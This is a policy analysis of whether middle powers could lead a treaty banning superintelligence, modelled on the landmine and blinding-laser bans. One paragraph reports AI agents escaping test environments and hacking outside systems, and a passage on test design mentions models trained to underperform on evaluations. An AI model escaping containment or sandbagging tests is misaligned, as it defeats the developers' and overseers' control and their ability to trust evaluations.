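Neither GDP nor population measures a country's influence over AI development. Miotti points out that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips. The Netherlands has about 0.2 per cent of the world's people. Taiwan would add little to either total, and it could hardly join as a state, since most governments don't recognise it as one. A coalition could therefore pass the GDP and population tests with little power to stop anyone from training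 a large model, while a much smaller group that included the chip suppliers could have considerable power to do so and still fail both tests.

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 dealt with a similar problem by requiring ratification by at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions before it took effect. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on shares of the chip supply chain. But the United States and China were among the first to ratify the Paris agreement, and its threshold would have been much harder to reach without them.

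### Whether members would hold together

Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what it would take to influence frontier developers from outside, and thinks this honesty shows why it won't happen. Members would have to commit everything, with no easy way to back out, and any of them could gain a great deal by defecting. They would use scarce leverage against a country many of them depend on for defence, for a global benefit their own voters might not notice. Leicht grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says using it would be economically suicidal.

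Penalties alone do not seem enough to prevent defection. The United States could offer one member a trade deal or better access to AI models while threatening another with tariffs, and the coalition's promise to share the costs would not remove the temptation to defect. The proposal's first version does not deal with this problem, as its authors acknowledge. They suggest very heavy penalties for defection, but think the coalition would ultimately need leaders who truly believed that superintelligence threatened their countries' existence.

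The EU shows how hard this might be. The GDP figures count it as a single member, but its sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, so one objection can block them. A process designed to avoid the consensus rule would therefore face it again when its largest member had to decide on sanctions. Five EU members left the mine ban because they feared Russia, and they would have to threaten an embargo against the ally they rely on most to defend them from it.

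The EU's experience with milder rules is not encouraging either. Its AI Act lets foreign companies sell AI in Europe if they meet certain conditions, which is far milder than restricting services by country of origin. Just Security reports that the European Commission has already begun to soften and delay parts of the Act under pressure. Leicht expects that if the rules for advanced models became a real burden, developers would ask the American government to help them avoid compliance.

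### Two appeals and no core group

A treaty process needs some governments to run it, as the core group did for the mine ban. The closest equivalents for frontier AI are two appeals from the autumn of 2026.

Stanciuc reported the first, a September call by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. The mandatory testing it asks for is a kind of limit if a failed test can stop a company from releasing a model.

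The second is the Paris call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

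Scott (2026) writes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce these promises.

Canada, the Netherlands and Norway all belonged to the core group for the mine ban, so half of the governments behind the Paris call have run a process like this before. The six are far below the proposed threshold, with about 7 per cent of world GDP and less than 2 per cent of world population. That would not matter much in a core group, whose job is to recruit others. A more serious problem is that neither appeal has led to a draft treaty, a government to lead the drafting or a signing date. Austria had circulated a full draft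 of the mine ban treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech.

The companies' involvement distinguishes the Paris call from the Brussels Declaration, which mine manufacturers were not invited to help write. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and by signing they made promises that their own government has not made. A treaty among the six states could not have achieved this. However, the text opens with a promise of advanced AI that is "widely available to all", and companies that sell frontier AI are unlikely to sign a document that leads to a ban on making it more capable.

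### Canada between leading and following

People who want a middle power to lead an AI agreement often look to Canada, partly because of Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Carney urged middle powers to combine their weight so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the few companies that own most of the world's large data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* names "variable geometry", or forming a different coalition for each issue, as a central idea in Carney's doctrine. This is close to how the Ottawa Process worked.

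Canada's own AI policy has focused on domestic issues rather than a treaty. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. The strategy that replaced it, AI for All, came out in June 2026. *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy aims for 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer by 2031 but gives no firm timetable for safety regulation. At the launch, Carney warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians and said the country had been slow to adopt it (South China Morning Post, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*, 2026).

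According to Just Security, Canada's AI strategy focuses mainly on public trust and adoption. The strategy relies on voluntary compliance by companies and designates no clear oversight authority. Canada could still lead a treaty process. When it called for a worldwide ban on mines in 1996, it had only a moratorium of its own, but it had at least begun to do at home what it was asking of others.

Less than two weeks after the launch, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review overseen by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes participants anonymously, as the meeting's rules required. Several thought that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, should create an authority over AI companies, independent of the United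 States and China. The article does not mention anyone bringing up the Mine Ban Treaty, which was signed in Ottawa in 1997.

One adviser said Carney's Davos speech had led to little meaningful follow-up, and that if he called for a pause in AI development tomorrow, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back up such a demand. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant, who had recently visited California, said people at the leading AI companies did not trust the American government to act in good faith and so wanted middle powers to step up. That account is second-hand and anonymous, so it shows little about how common the view is.

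In the same week, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. A US-led coalition is hard to reconcile with the independent authority that the Ottawa participants had in mind. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Axworthy, by contrast, had surprised his partners by setting a deadline for the mine ban treaty.

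Some Canadian legislators want to go further and have signed a statement, organised by ControlAI, that says Canada "should negotiate an international 'trust but verify' regime" to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories include three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, an independent and seven senators, and Martin Champoux signed for the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. Two of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are former cabinet ministers. The statement doesn't commit the government, but support across parties would make it easier for a minister to act. André Ouellet did something similar when he said publicly, before his government had agreed, that he thought mines should be banned.

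### The case for Britain

The United Kingdom has some advantages that Canada lacks. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, which led to the report that Bengio oversees. It also has a government institute that tests frontier models. Google DeepMind is based in London, and although an American company owns it, British law applies to its British staff and offices. A British government that agreed to limits would therefore be restricting work done in its own country. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned about superintelligence and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

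The British government has been more cautious. In February 2025, it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and it was not among the six governments that first signed the Paris call in November 2026. In Geneva that month, it did not back the 50 states that wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons. Britain is also one of Washington's closest partners in defence and intelligence, so it has more to lose from a quarrel. Gordon Brown's decision on cluster munitions shows that a British prime minister can overrule officials and disappoint the Americans late in a negotiation, although Norway had started that process.

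### Limits on AI or more of it

Many plans for middle powers are about acquiring AI and have little to do with restricting it. The phrase *middle power* has become common in AI policy, so readers can easily confuse support for one kind of plan with support for the other.

Brookings warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually narrow the choices of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, and recommends that they commit to buying from one another's companies. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, argues for "sovereign AI", a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published at Oxford, proposes that a group of countries build advanced AI together, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker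 Airbus as precedents.

Forethought, a research organisation, takes nearly the opposite approach and doubts that middle powers could ever catch up with the United States. It suggests that they bargain with Washington for access to American frontier AI, and keep some leverage by building factories, robots and semiconductors. One idea for making such a bargain last is to place American data centres where other countries could easily attack them.

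Canada is mostly following the first kind of plan. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) describes how Solomon presented an alliance with Germany at a conference in September. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his country does not want to rely on American hyperscalers. Avoiding that reliance will be expensive. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, several times the C$2 billion the Canadian government has pledged for computing power.

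These plans could help or hinder a treaty. A country with its own frontier project would have something to give up, as most signatories of the mine ban did, and its signature would matter more. Leicht makes the related argument that middle powers could influence AI development only from a position of economic strength. But a government will be slower to support limits if it has spent billions on a national AI company and promised voters jobs from it, given that defence ministries defended even mines that cost a few dollars each.

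### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The United States has shown that it can cut off other countries' access to frontier AI at short notice. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Miotti says Anthropic had to disable both as a result. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a "kill-switch" moment for Canada, which was already in a trade war with the United States.

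An episode like this gives middle powers a good reason to act together, since the United States decided alone and its allies had no say. But the immediate lesson for most governments was probably that they needed a supply of AI that nobody else could cut off, which is a reason to build national capacity instead. The episode also showed how easily the United States could punish a government for joining a treaty that Washington disliked, or reward one for staying out.

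An American-led coalition like the one the companies proposed at the G7 would be an attractive alternative for many allies. They could expect to keep access to the best models and have some influence over safety standards without having to threaten anyone. But they would have to accept that Washington could change the terms.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. The offer would appeal to countries like Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, whose populations could bring the proposed middle-power treaty into force. If they joined the treaty while China stayed out, they would have to restrict Chinese AI services as well as American ones. Alfour and colleagues expect trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the coalition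 grows, but these four countries would have to join before the restrictions took effect.

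## Speed, voting rules and humanitarian framing applied to frontier AI

The Ottawa Process took 14 months from Axworthy's speech to the signing of the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force about 15 months later. This was very fast for arms control, but frontier AI can change a great deal in 29 months.

### The landmine timetable against AI progress

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can figure out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, on the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. In the Ottawa Process, eight months after Axworthy's speech, governments were meeting in Brussels to endorse a draft and had not yet begun formal negotiations.

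The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The table applies the landmine timetable to a hypothetical AI process that began in December 2026, and shows how much task size would grow if that rate held.

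| Step | Landmines | AI process begun on 5 December 2026 | Growth in task size by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline announced | 5 October 1996 | 5 December 2026 | None |
| Declaration endorsing a draft | 27 June 1997 | August 2027 | 2 to 5 times |
| Text adopted | 18 September 1997 | November 2027 | 3 to 7 times |
| Signing | 3 December 1997 | February 2028 | 4 to 11 times |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | May 2029 | 18 to 150 times |

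The trend may not last, and software tasks are only part of what frontier AI does. But even on the low estimate, AI systems would be far more capable when the treaty took effect than any its drafters had seen. Austria's drafters did not have this problem, because mines worked the same way in 1999 as in 1996.

This is also an argument for speed. If AI changes this much in 29 months, a treaty that takes a decade would be hopeless, and an Ottawa-style process at least loses less time than the alternatives. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seems to agree. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks.

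Guterres's deadline is shorter than Axworthy's, but he has less to back it up. Axworthy could offer a city, a date and a government to host the signing, whereas Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he also wants the framework to be globally inclusive. Canada and its partners, by contrast, saved time by negotiating only with states that already accepted a ban.

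Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, governments can't choose when to start, but they can have a text ready. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for drafting a complete agreement now, although they see no political will to adopt it.

### A text that can outlast the technology

Suppose negotiators in March 2026 had decided to restrict any system that scored above 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Two companies had passed that mark by November, though it might have seemed far off in March. The negotiators would also have had to specify how to run the test, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A developer that wanted to stay under the limit could also train its model to do badly on the test.

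Scher and colleagues use computing power instead. They would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors could in principle apply such a limit before a system exists, which is impossible with a test score. But a fixed limit becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms and data produce more capable models with the same computing power. A legal model in 2029 could be much more capable than a legal model in 2026. Their draft agreement therefore lets members change the thresholds after it takes effect. To keep changes quick, Scher and colleagues would limit how many countries must approve them, starting with the United States and China.

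Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose to separate what should last from what will change. Governments would first sign a general convention on aims and procedures, then negotiate protocols on particular subjects. A protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules.
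- Developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the next tier.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed.

The treaty's wording could stay the same while scientists reassessed which systems belonged in which tier.

This is a sensible way to write a lasting text, but it postpones the hardest argument. Governments could sign the framework in 14 months without restricting anything. The UN climate convention of 1992 was such a framework. Its first protocol with binding targets was agreed in Kyoto in 1997 and took effect only in 2005. The CCW has the same structure, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing on a protocol.

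### A draft without a settled aim

Austria's early draft of the mine ban treaty was useful because its readers already knew they wanted to ban anti-personnel mines. That aim was simple, so delegates could spend their time on deadlines and definitions.

Draft treaties on frontier AI already exist, but governments do not agree on an aim. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Barbados summit, which was nominally about safety, participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the summit's call to action asked for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

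In September, a group of governments led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. That aim can be stated as briefly as a mine ban, but it doesn't specify what a government should stop doing. Aguirre, who heads a campaign group called the Future of Life Institute, wants four measures, each of which could take up its own conference: licences for developers, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, and a ban from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements.

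A ban on superintelligence comes closest to the mine ban in simplicity. So far, mainly campaigners, scientists and individual legislators support it, whereas about 50 governments already favoured a mine ban when Axworthy spoke.

### Which forum would governments be leaving?

Unlike Canada and Norway, which left forums that had visibly failed, a government that wanted binding limits on frontier AI would have no such forum to leave.

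The Global Dialogue has the widest membership. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus, and between 163 and nearly 170 states, depending on the account, attended its two-day meeting in Geneva. Its mandate is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, whose themes include digital divides, infrastructure, human rights and child protection, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that states said very little in their statements about a forum for preventing AI from endangering peace or security. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

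Other meetings have not filled the gap. The AI safety summits have produced declarations, a scientific report and a network of testing institutes. The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI and human rights that could apply to frontier models, but it lets each member decide how far it covers private companies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

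Organisers who start from nothing could choose their own rules from the first day, and nobody could accuse them of walking out of existing talks.

The failed talks on mines helped the Ottawa Process. They produced a definition to improve on, a group of diplomats who knew the subject and one another, and a shared disappointment in May 1996 that Canada could use. The rival forum for mines was also deadlocked, whereas the American and Chinese projects for AI are already recruiting members, including some governments that a treaty would need. The Netherlands, for example, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, five months before it signed the Paris call on AI safety.

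### What a majority vote would change

A two-thirds rule would matter for frontier AI because the United States or China could offer a government cheap access to AI models in return for an objection. One such deal would be enough to block a treaty under consensus, but in a conference of 60 states with a two-thirds rule, it would take 21 deals.

The rule would give less protection against a large bloc. The European Union's 27 members, voting together, could defeat any proposal in a conference of up to 80 states. The EU has just deferred its AI Act's obligations on high-risk systems by 16 months, so supporters of strict limits can't rely on its votes.

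Voting also can't bind states that stay away. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A treaty adopted by every other country would directly cover about a tenth of that computing power. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Majority voting may be most useful after a treaty takes effect. If members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that protects the ozone layer, cannot reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds even the members who voted against it. A similar rule could let members of an AI treaty update its computing threshold without sending the treaty back to every parliament. It would also make governments warier of joining, since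 they would be agreeing in advance to limits that had not yet been written.

### Harm that has happened and harm that people predict

Landmine campaigners could connect each injury to the weapon they wanted to ban. Frontier AI has now caused harm too, but most of the harm that is easiest to document does not come from the systems a treaty would prohibit.

Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions, has faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide how far a chatbot contributed to a death. The UN panel has also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. Like the mine campaign's evidence, this evidence concerns particular people whose families can speak for them. But a government can respond to it with age limits,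 product rules and damages, and a ban on superintelligence would leave these chatbots on sale.

Recent security incidents are closer to what treaty supporters fear. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Less than two weeks later, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experimental models had also escaped and hacked into outside systems. The UN panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Governments paid attention, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council in September.

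This is politically stronger evidence than anything campaigners had a year earlier, because AI systems did something their developers had tried to prevent. But the direct victims were companies.

The main argument for a ban is still about future harm. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Nobody can check these judgements against a count of victims. Still, mine manufacturers gave no comparable warnings about their products. It is unusual for the people building a technology to supply so much of the case against it, even if some of them also benefit from making it sound powerful.

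The UN panel argues that if governments wait for clear evidence, it may be too late to act. That is true of an irreversible catastrophe, but it is not a reason to accept every prediction of one. Governments still have to decide which predictions justify giving something up.

Humanitarian framing also gave the mine ban a regional base of support that an AI treaty lacks. Mines did much of their damage in poor countries, and African states became the largest bloc for a ban without exceptions. Many of the same governments now see lack of access to AI as the more immediate harm. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A campaign that asked such countries to support a ban would have to show them that they could still get the AI they want.

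### Why the ban on blinding lasers worked

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for acting on predicted harm. In *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first prohibition of a weapon before battlefield deployment since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The campaign did not depend on counting casualties, though there may already have been a few victims. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier who lost his sight to a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991.

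Persuading governments to ban blinding laser weapons took a long time. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts that in 1986 Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. One of them compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents kept saying it was better to be blinded than killed.

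In January 1995, the United States was the only government to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. An American company was about to make a rifle-mounted laser for the US Army that could blind a person a kilometre away. According to Doswald-Beck, these products ended many ministries' indifference. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American weapons in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban.

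Delegates then negotiated the text by consensus in only four half-day sessions, at the same conference where talks on mines broke down. A narrow aim that the military powers will accept can therefore account for a good part of the speed that people credit to leaving the consensus forums. Ratification was slower, and the laser ban took effect almost three years after its adoption, compared with less than eighteen months for the mine ban.

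Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* explains the success of the ban on blinding lasers by emphasising public revulsion, the danger to civilians and the fear that the weapon would spread. A blinding laser would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts expected rich countries to keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Armies therefore had reason to prefer that nobody had the weapon.

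Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, puts more weight on how little armies gave up. The ban on blinding lasers was narrow, governments understood exactly what the weapon did, and other tools, such as lasers that dazzle temporarily, could do much the same job. Crootof's explanation fits the record better, because public revulsion was just as strong over mines, yet the same conference failed to ban them. Human Rights Watch is probably right that fear of blinding lasers spreading helped, but that fear could be decisive only because armies could do without them.

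Crootof lists a dozen traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and superintelligence has few of them. It would be new, enormously disruptive and, if it worked as developers hope, more useful than anything else a state could own. One trait does favour a ban, since superintelligence does not exist yet and so no army depends on it. The argument about spread also applies, and is stronger if nobody can control the system, because an army with a blinding laser could at least choose where to point it. Miotti argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including that country, to build superintelligence. A government that expected to keep control of its own system would disagree, and this is where the comparison with lasers is weakest.

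### Benefits that mines never had

Mines had no civilian use, so civilians lost nothing when armies gave them up. By contrast, Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up economic growth and to help cure diseases and develop green technology. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo some of these benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The laser ban dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Many governments stressed that the text had to protect the lasers their armies already used for other purposes. The protocol bans only laser weapons specifically designed to blind, and does not cover blindness incidental to legitimate uses. Supporters of a superintelligence ban want a similar distinction. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to safe existing AI, and Aguirre says that controllable tools could still drive scientific discovery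 and cure diseases.

If the ban's supporters are right, it would sacrifice far fewer of AI's benefits than its critics fear. But the ban on blinding lasers could spare laser range-finders because the two were different products with different designs. The general ability that helps an AI system find a new drug may also help it do AI research or break into a computer, and developers get both from the same training. Nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain under a limit low enough to be safe.

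### Saying what is banned

Treaty supporters do not yet agree on a definition of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues say "most or all". Miotti adds that such a system would be fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. The first definition would exclude a system that outdid people at every task but one, and Miotti's would exclude a very capable system that always waited for instructions. None of the three definitions includes signs that an inspector could look for before such a system is built.

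Negotiators on lasers faced a milder version of this problem when they argued over whether "specifically designed" to blind meant exclusively, primarily or as one purpose among several. The ICRC persuaded delegates to settle the question in the text of the laser protocol, which covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. This approach would be harder to apply to AI. OpenAI's chief executive has called his firm a superintelligence research company, but a ban that depended on purpose would mostly lead companies to describe their work differently.

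Delegates also wanted a numerical threshold for blindness. A specialist had told them that the standard eye chart measured blurred vision and was a poor guide to the holes that a laser burns in the retina. They still chose a score on the chart, alongside a description in words, because it was the only measure that every country recognised. One delegation said that its weapons designers needed the figure too, presumably to know what the rules would allow.

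A computing threshold would have the same flaws, with more at stake. Scher and colleagues mention two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, that took four to five times as much computing power to train as the limit they propose. The limit would therefore prohibit new training runs of that size, even though people already use such models and few would call them superintelligent. A limit high enough to allow such models might also allow dangerous ones as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high, because nobody knows where the danger begins. That is reasonable given their view of the risk, but the ban would cover much more than superintelligence.

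The laser negotiators also made agreement easier by leaving out production. Ten states wanted to ban it, but four objected that this would require inspections, so the protocol covers only use and transfer. The negotiators could leave production out because a blinding laser harms nobody until someone uses it. Supporters of a superintelligence ban think the danger may begin as soon as a company has built the system, before anyone decides to use it, so their treaty would have to cover development from the start.

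## Membership and verification applied to frontier AI

A frontier AI treaty led by middle powers would probably start without the United States and China. It could still work if members restrained their own developers, shamed outsiders into restraint, or withheld markets and supplies that outsiders need. The Mine Ban Treaty relied mostly on its members' own restraint, with some help from stigma, and did not use trade pressure.

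### What members could give up

States that joined the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Those mines can no longer hurt anyone, regardless of what Russia or China does with its own.

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but far fewer have frontier AI to give up. Winter-Levy (2026) observes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that American companies produce the most powerful models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts them about seven months ahead of China's. By the UN panel's count, the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

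The remaining tenth is still enough to train large models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calculate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would take two years to reach their limit of 10^24 operations. At the same rate, 1,000 of them would take about 12 days, and they would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices. Companies in many middle powers could afford that, so a treaty with this limit would make them give up training runs they could otherwise do. But stopping them would do little good while American and Chinese developers, who are closer to superintelligence, carried on.

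Restraint by middle powers is a poor substitute for an agreement between the United States and China, but it could make such an agreement last much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Why one outsider matters more

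The Mine Ban Treaty could succeed in one country and fail in another because mines injure people where they are laid. Mines laid by Myanmar's army, for example, do not make Croatia's cleared fields dangerous again. Superintelligence, if its critics are right, would endanger people everywhere, including in countries that had renounced it.

Scher and colleagues compare the problem with nuclear non-proliferation. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members and usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Four exceptions in more than half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but they think a single exception for superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft treaty therefore requires members to prevent superintelligence at home and to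 help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that leaders who understood the danger would join a ban to save their own lives. It grants that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might gamble, but argues that this leader would have misjudged the odds. Against such a leader, it proposes pressure from an alliance of major powers and, as a last resort, military force.

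This assumes agreement on the point that governments dispute. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has warned of catastrophe, runs a company that builds frontier AI. A leader might also accept a high estimate of the danger and continue anyway, believing that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. The mine ban could work despite some governments disagreeing with it because those governments did not undo what its members had achieved.

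A ban on superintelligence could fail completely because of one country outside it, but outsiders would matter less to a treaty with a narrower aim. A country can protect its teenagers from a harmful chatbot whatever its neighbours do. AI-assisted hacking is harder to keep out, since attackers can use models from abroad, but fewer dangerous models would still mean fewer attacks. A treaty on such harms could start with partial membership and do some good at once.

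### Stigma and the people who build AI

Stigma had a weak effect on the major armies, but it may affect AI developers more because they sell to the public in many countries and depend on a small number of specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common view that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so stigmatizing dangerous research might influence many of them.

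At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. A treaty among middle powers could encourage similar restraint in AI, but it would not make the work illegal in California or Beijing. Some of the people involved already think the work is dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, an argument that disapproval alone does not answer.

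Campaigners would also find it harder to detect violations. Exploding mines leave craters and casualties, and the Landmine Monitor can collect reports of both. Outsiders can see that a company has built a large data centre, but not what its chips are calculating. If the company keeps the resulting model for its own use, they may never find out what it trained.

Finke expects even the members of an AI agreement to comply mainly to protect their reputations, assuming they cannot switch off one another's chips. A good reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still need to trade with the rest. Finke is uncertain whether they will, and if they don't, stigma will lose most of its force.

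### Chips as leverage

Some middle powers have more influence through the supply of AI chips than through their own AI companies. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan control two of the chokepoints, and two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. In principle, a few governments could slow AI development almost everywhere by restricting this supply.

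An embargo on AI chips would take time to work, because chips remain useful for a few years and developers could keep training models with the ones they have. The delay is a serious drawback if the danger is close. A new embargo would also hurt American companies most, at least at first, and could help Chinese ones catch up, because American export controls already restrict China's access to the best chips and China is building its own supply chain.

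The United States could retaliate by cutting off access to its models again. Winter-Levy notes that it did so in June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, though it later restored access. Winter-Levy expects tighter controls if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheaper ones. Middle powers' leverage over supplies would be most valuable then, and Winter-Levy recommends that they use it to secure their access to frontier AI.

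A country can't easily use the same leverage for a treaty as well. If the Dutch government threatened to withhold ASML's machines unless it got access to American models, Washington could agree without giving up much. If the Dutch instead demanded that American companies stop building better models, they would probably lose the access too. This is a problem for the sanctions-based proposal by Alfour and colleagues, which asks members to give up a useful bargaining tool for a result that none of them can secure alone.

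### Could a partial treaty grow?

Supporters of a partial treaty reply that it can set a standard that others adopt later. Wan, Tefera and colleagues make this argument about autonomous weapons in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They want willing states to copy Norway's process on cluster munitions, because standards "have a way of spreading" once they exist.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for the idea that holdouts may join a treaty later. France and China stayed out when it took effect in 1970, but both joined in 1992. However, the United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban in the 27 years since it entered into force, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Even if holdouts from an AI treaty followed the example of France and China, they would take 22 years to join, which is a very long time in AI.

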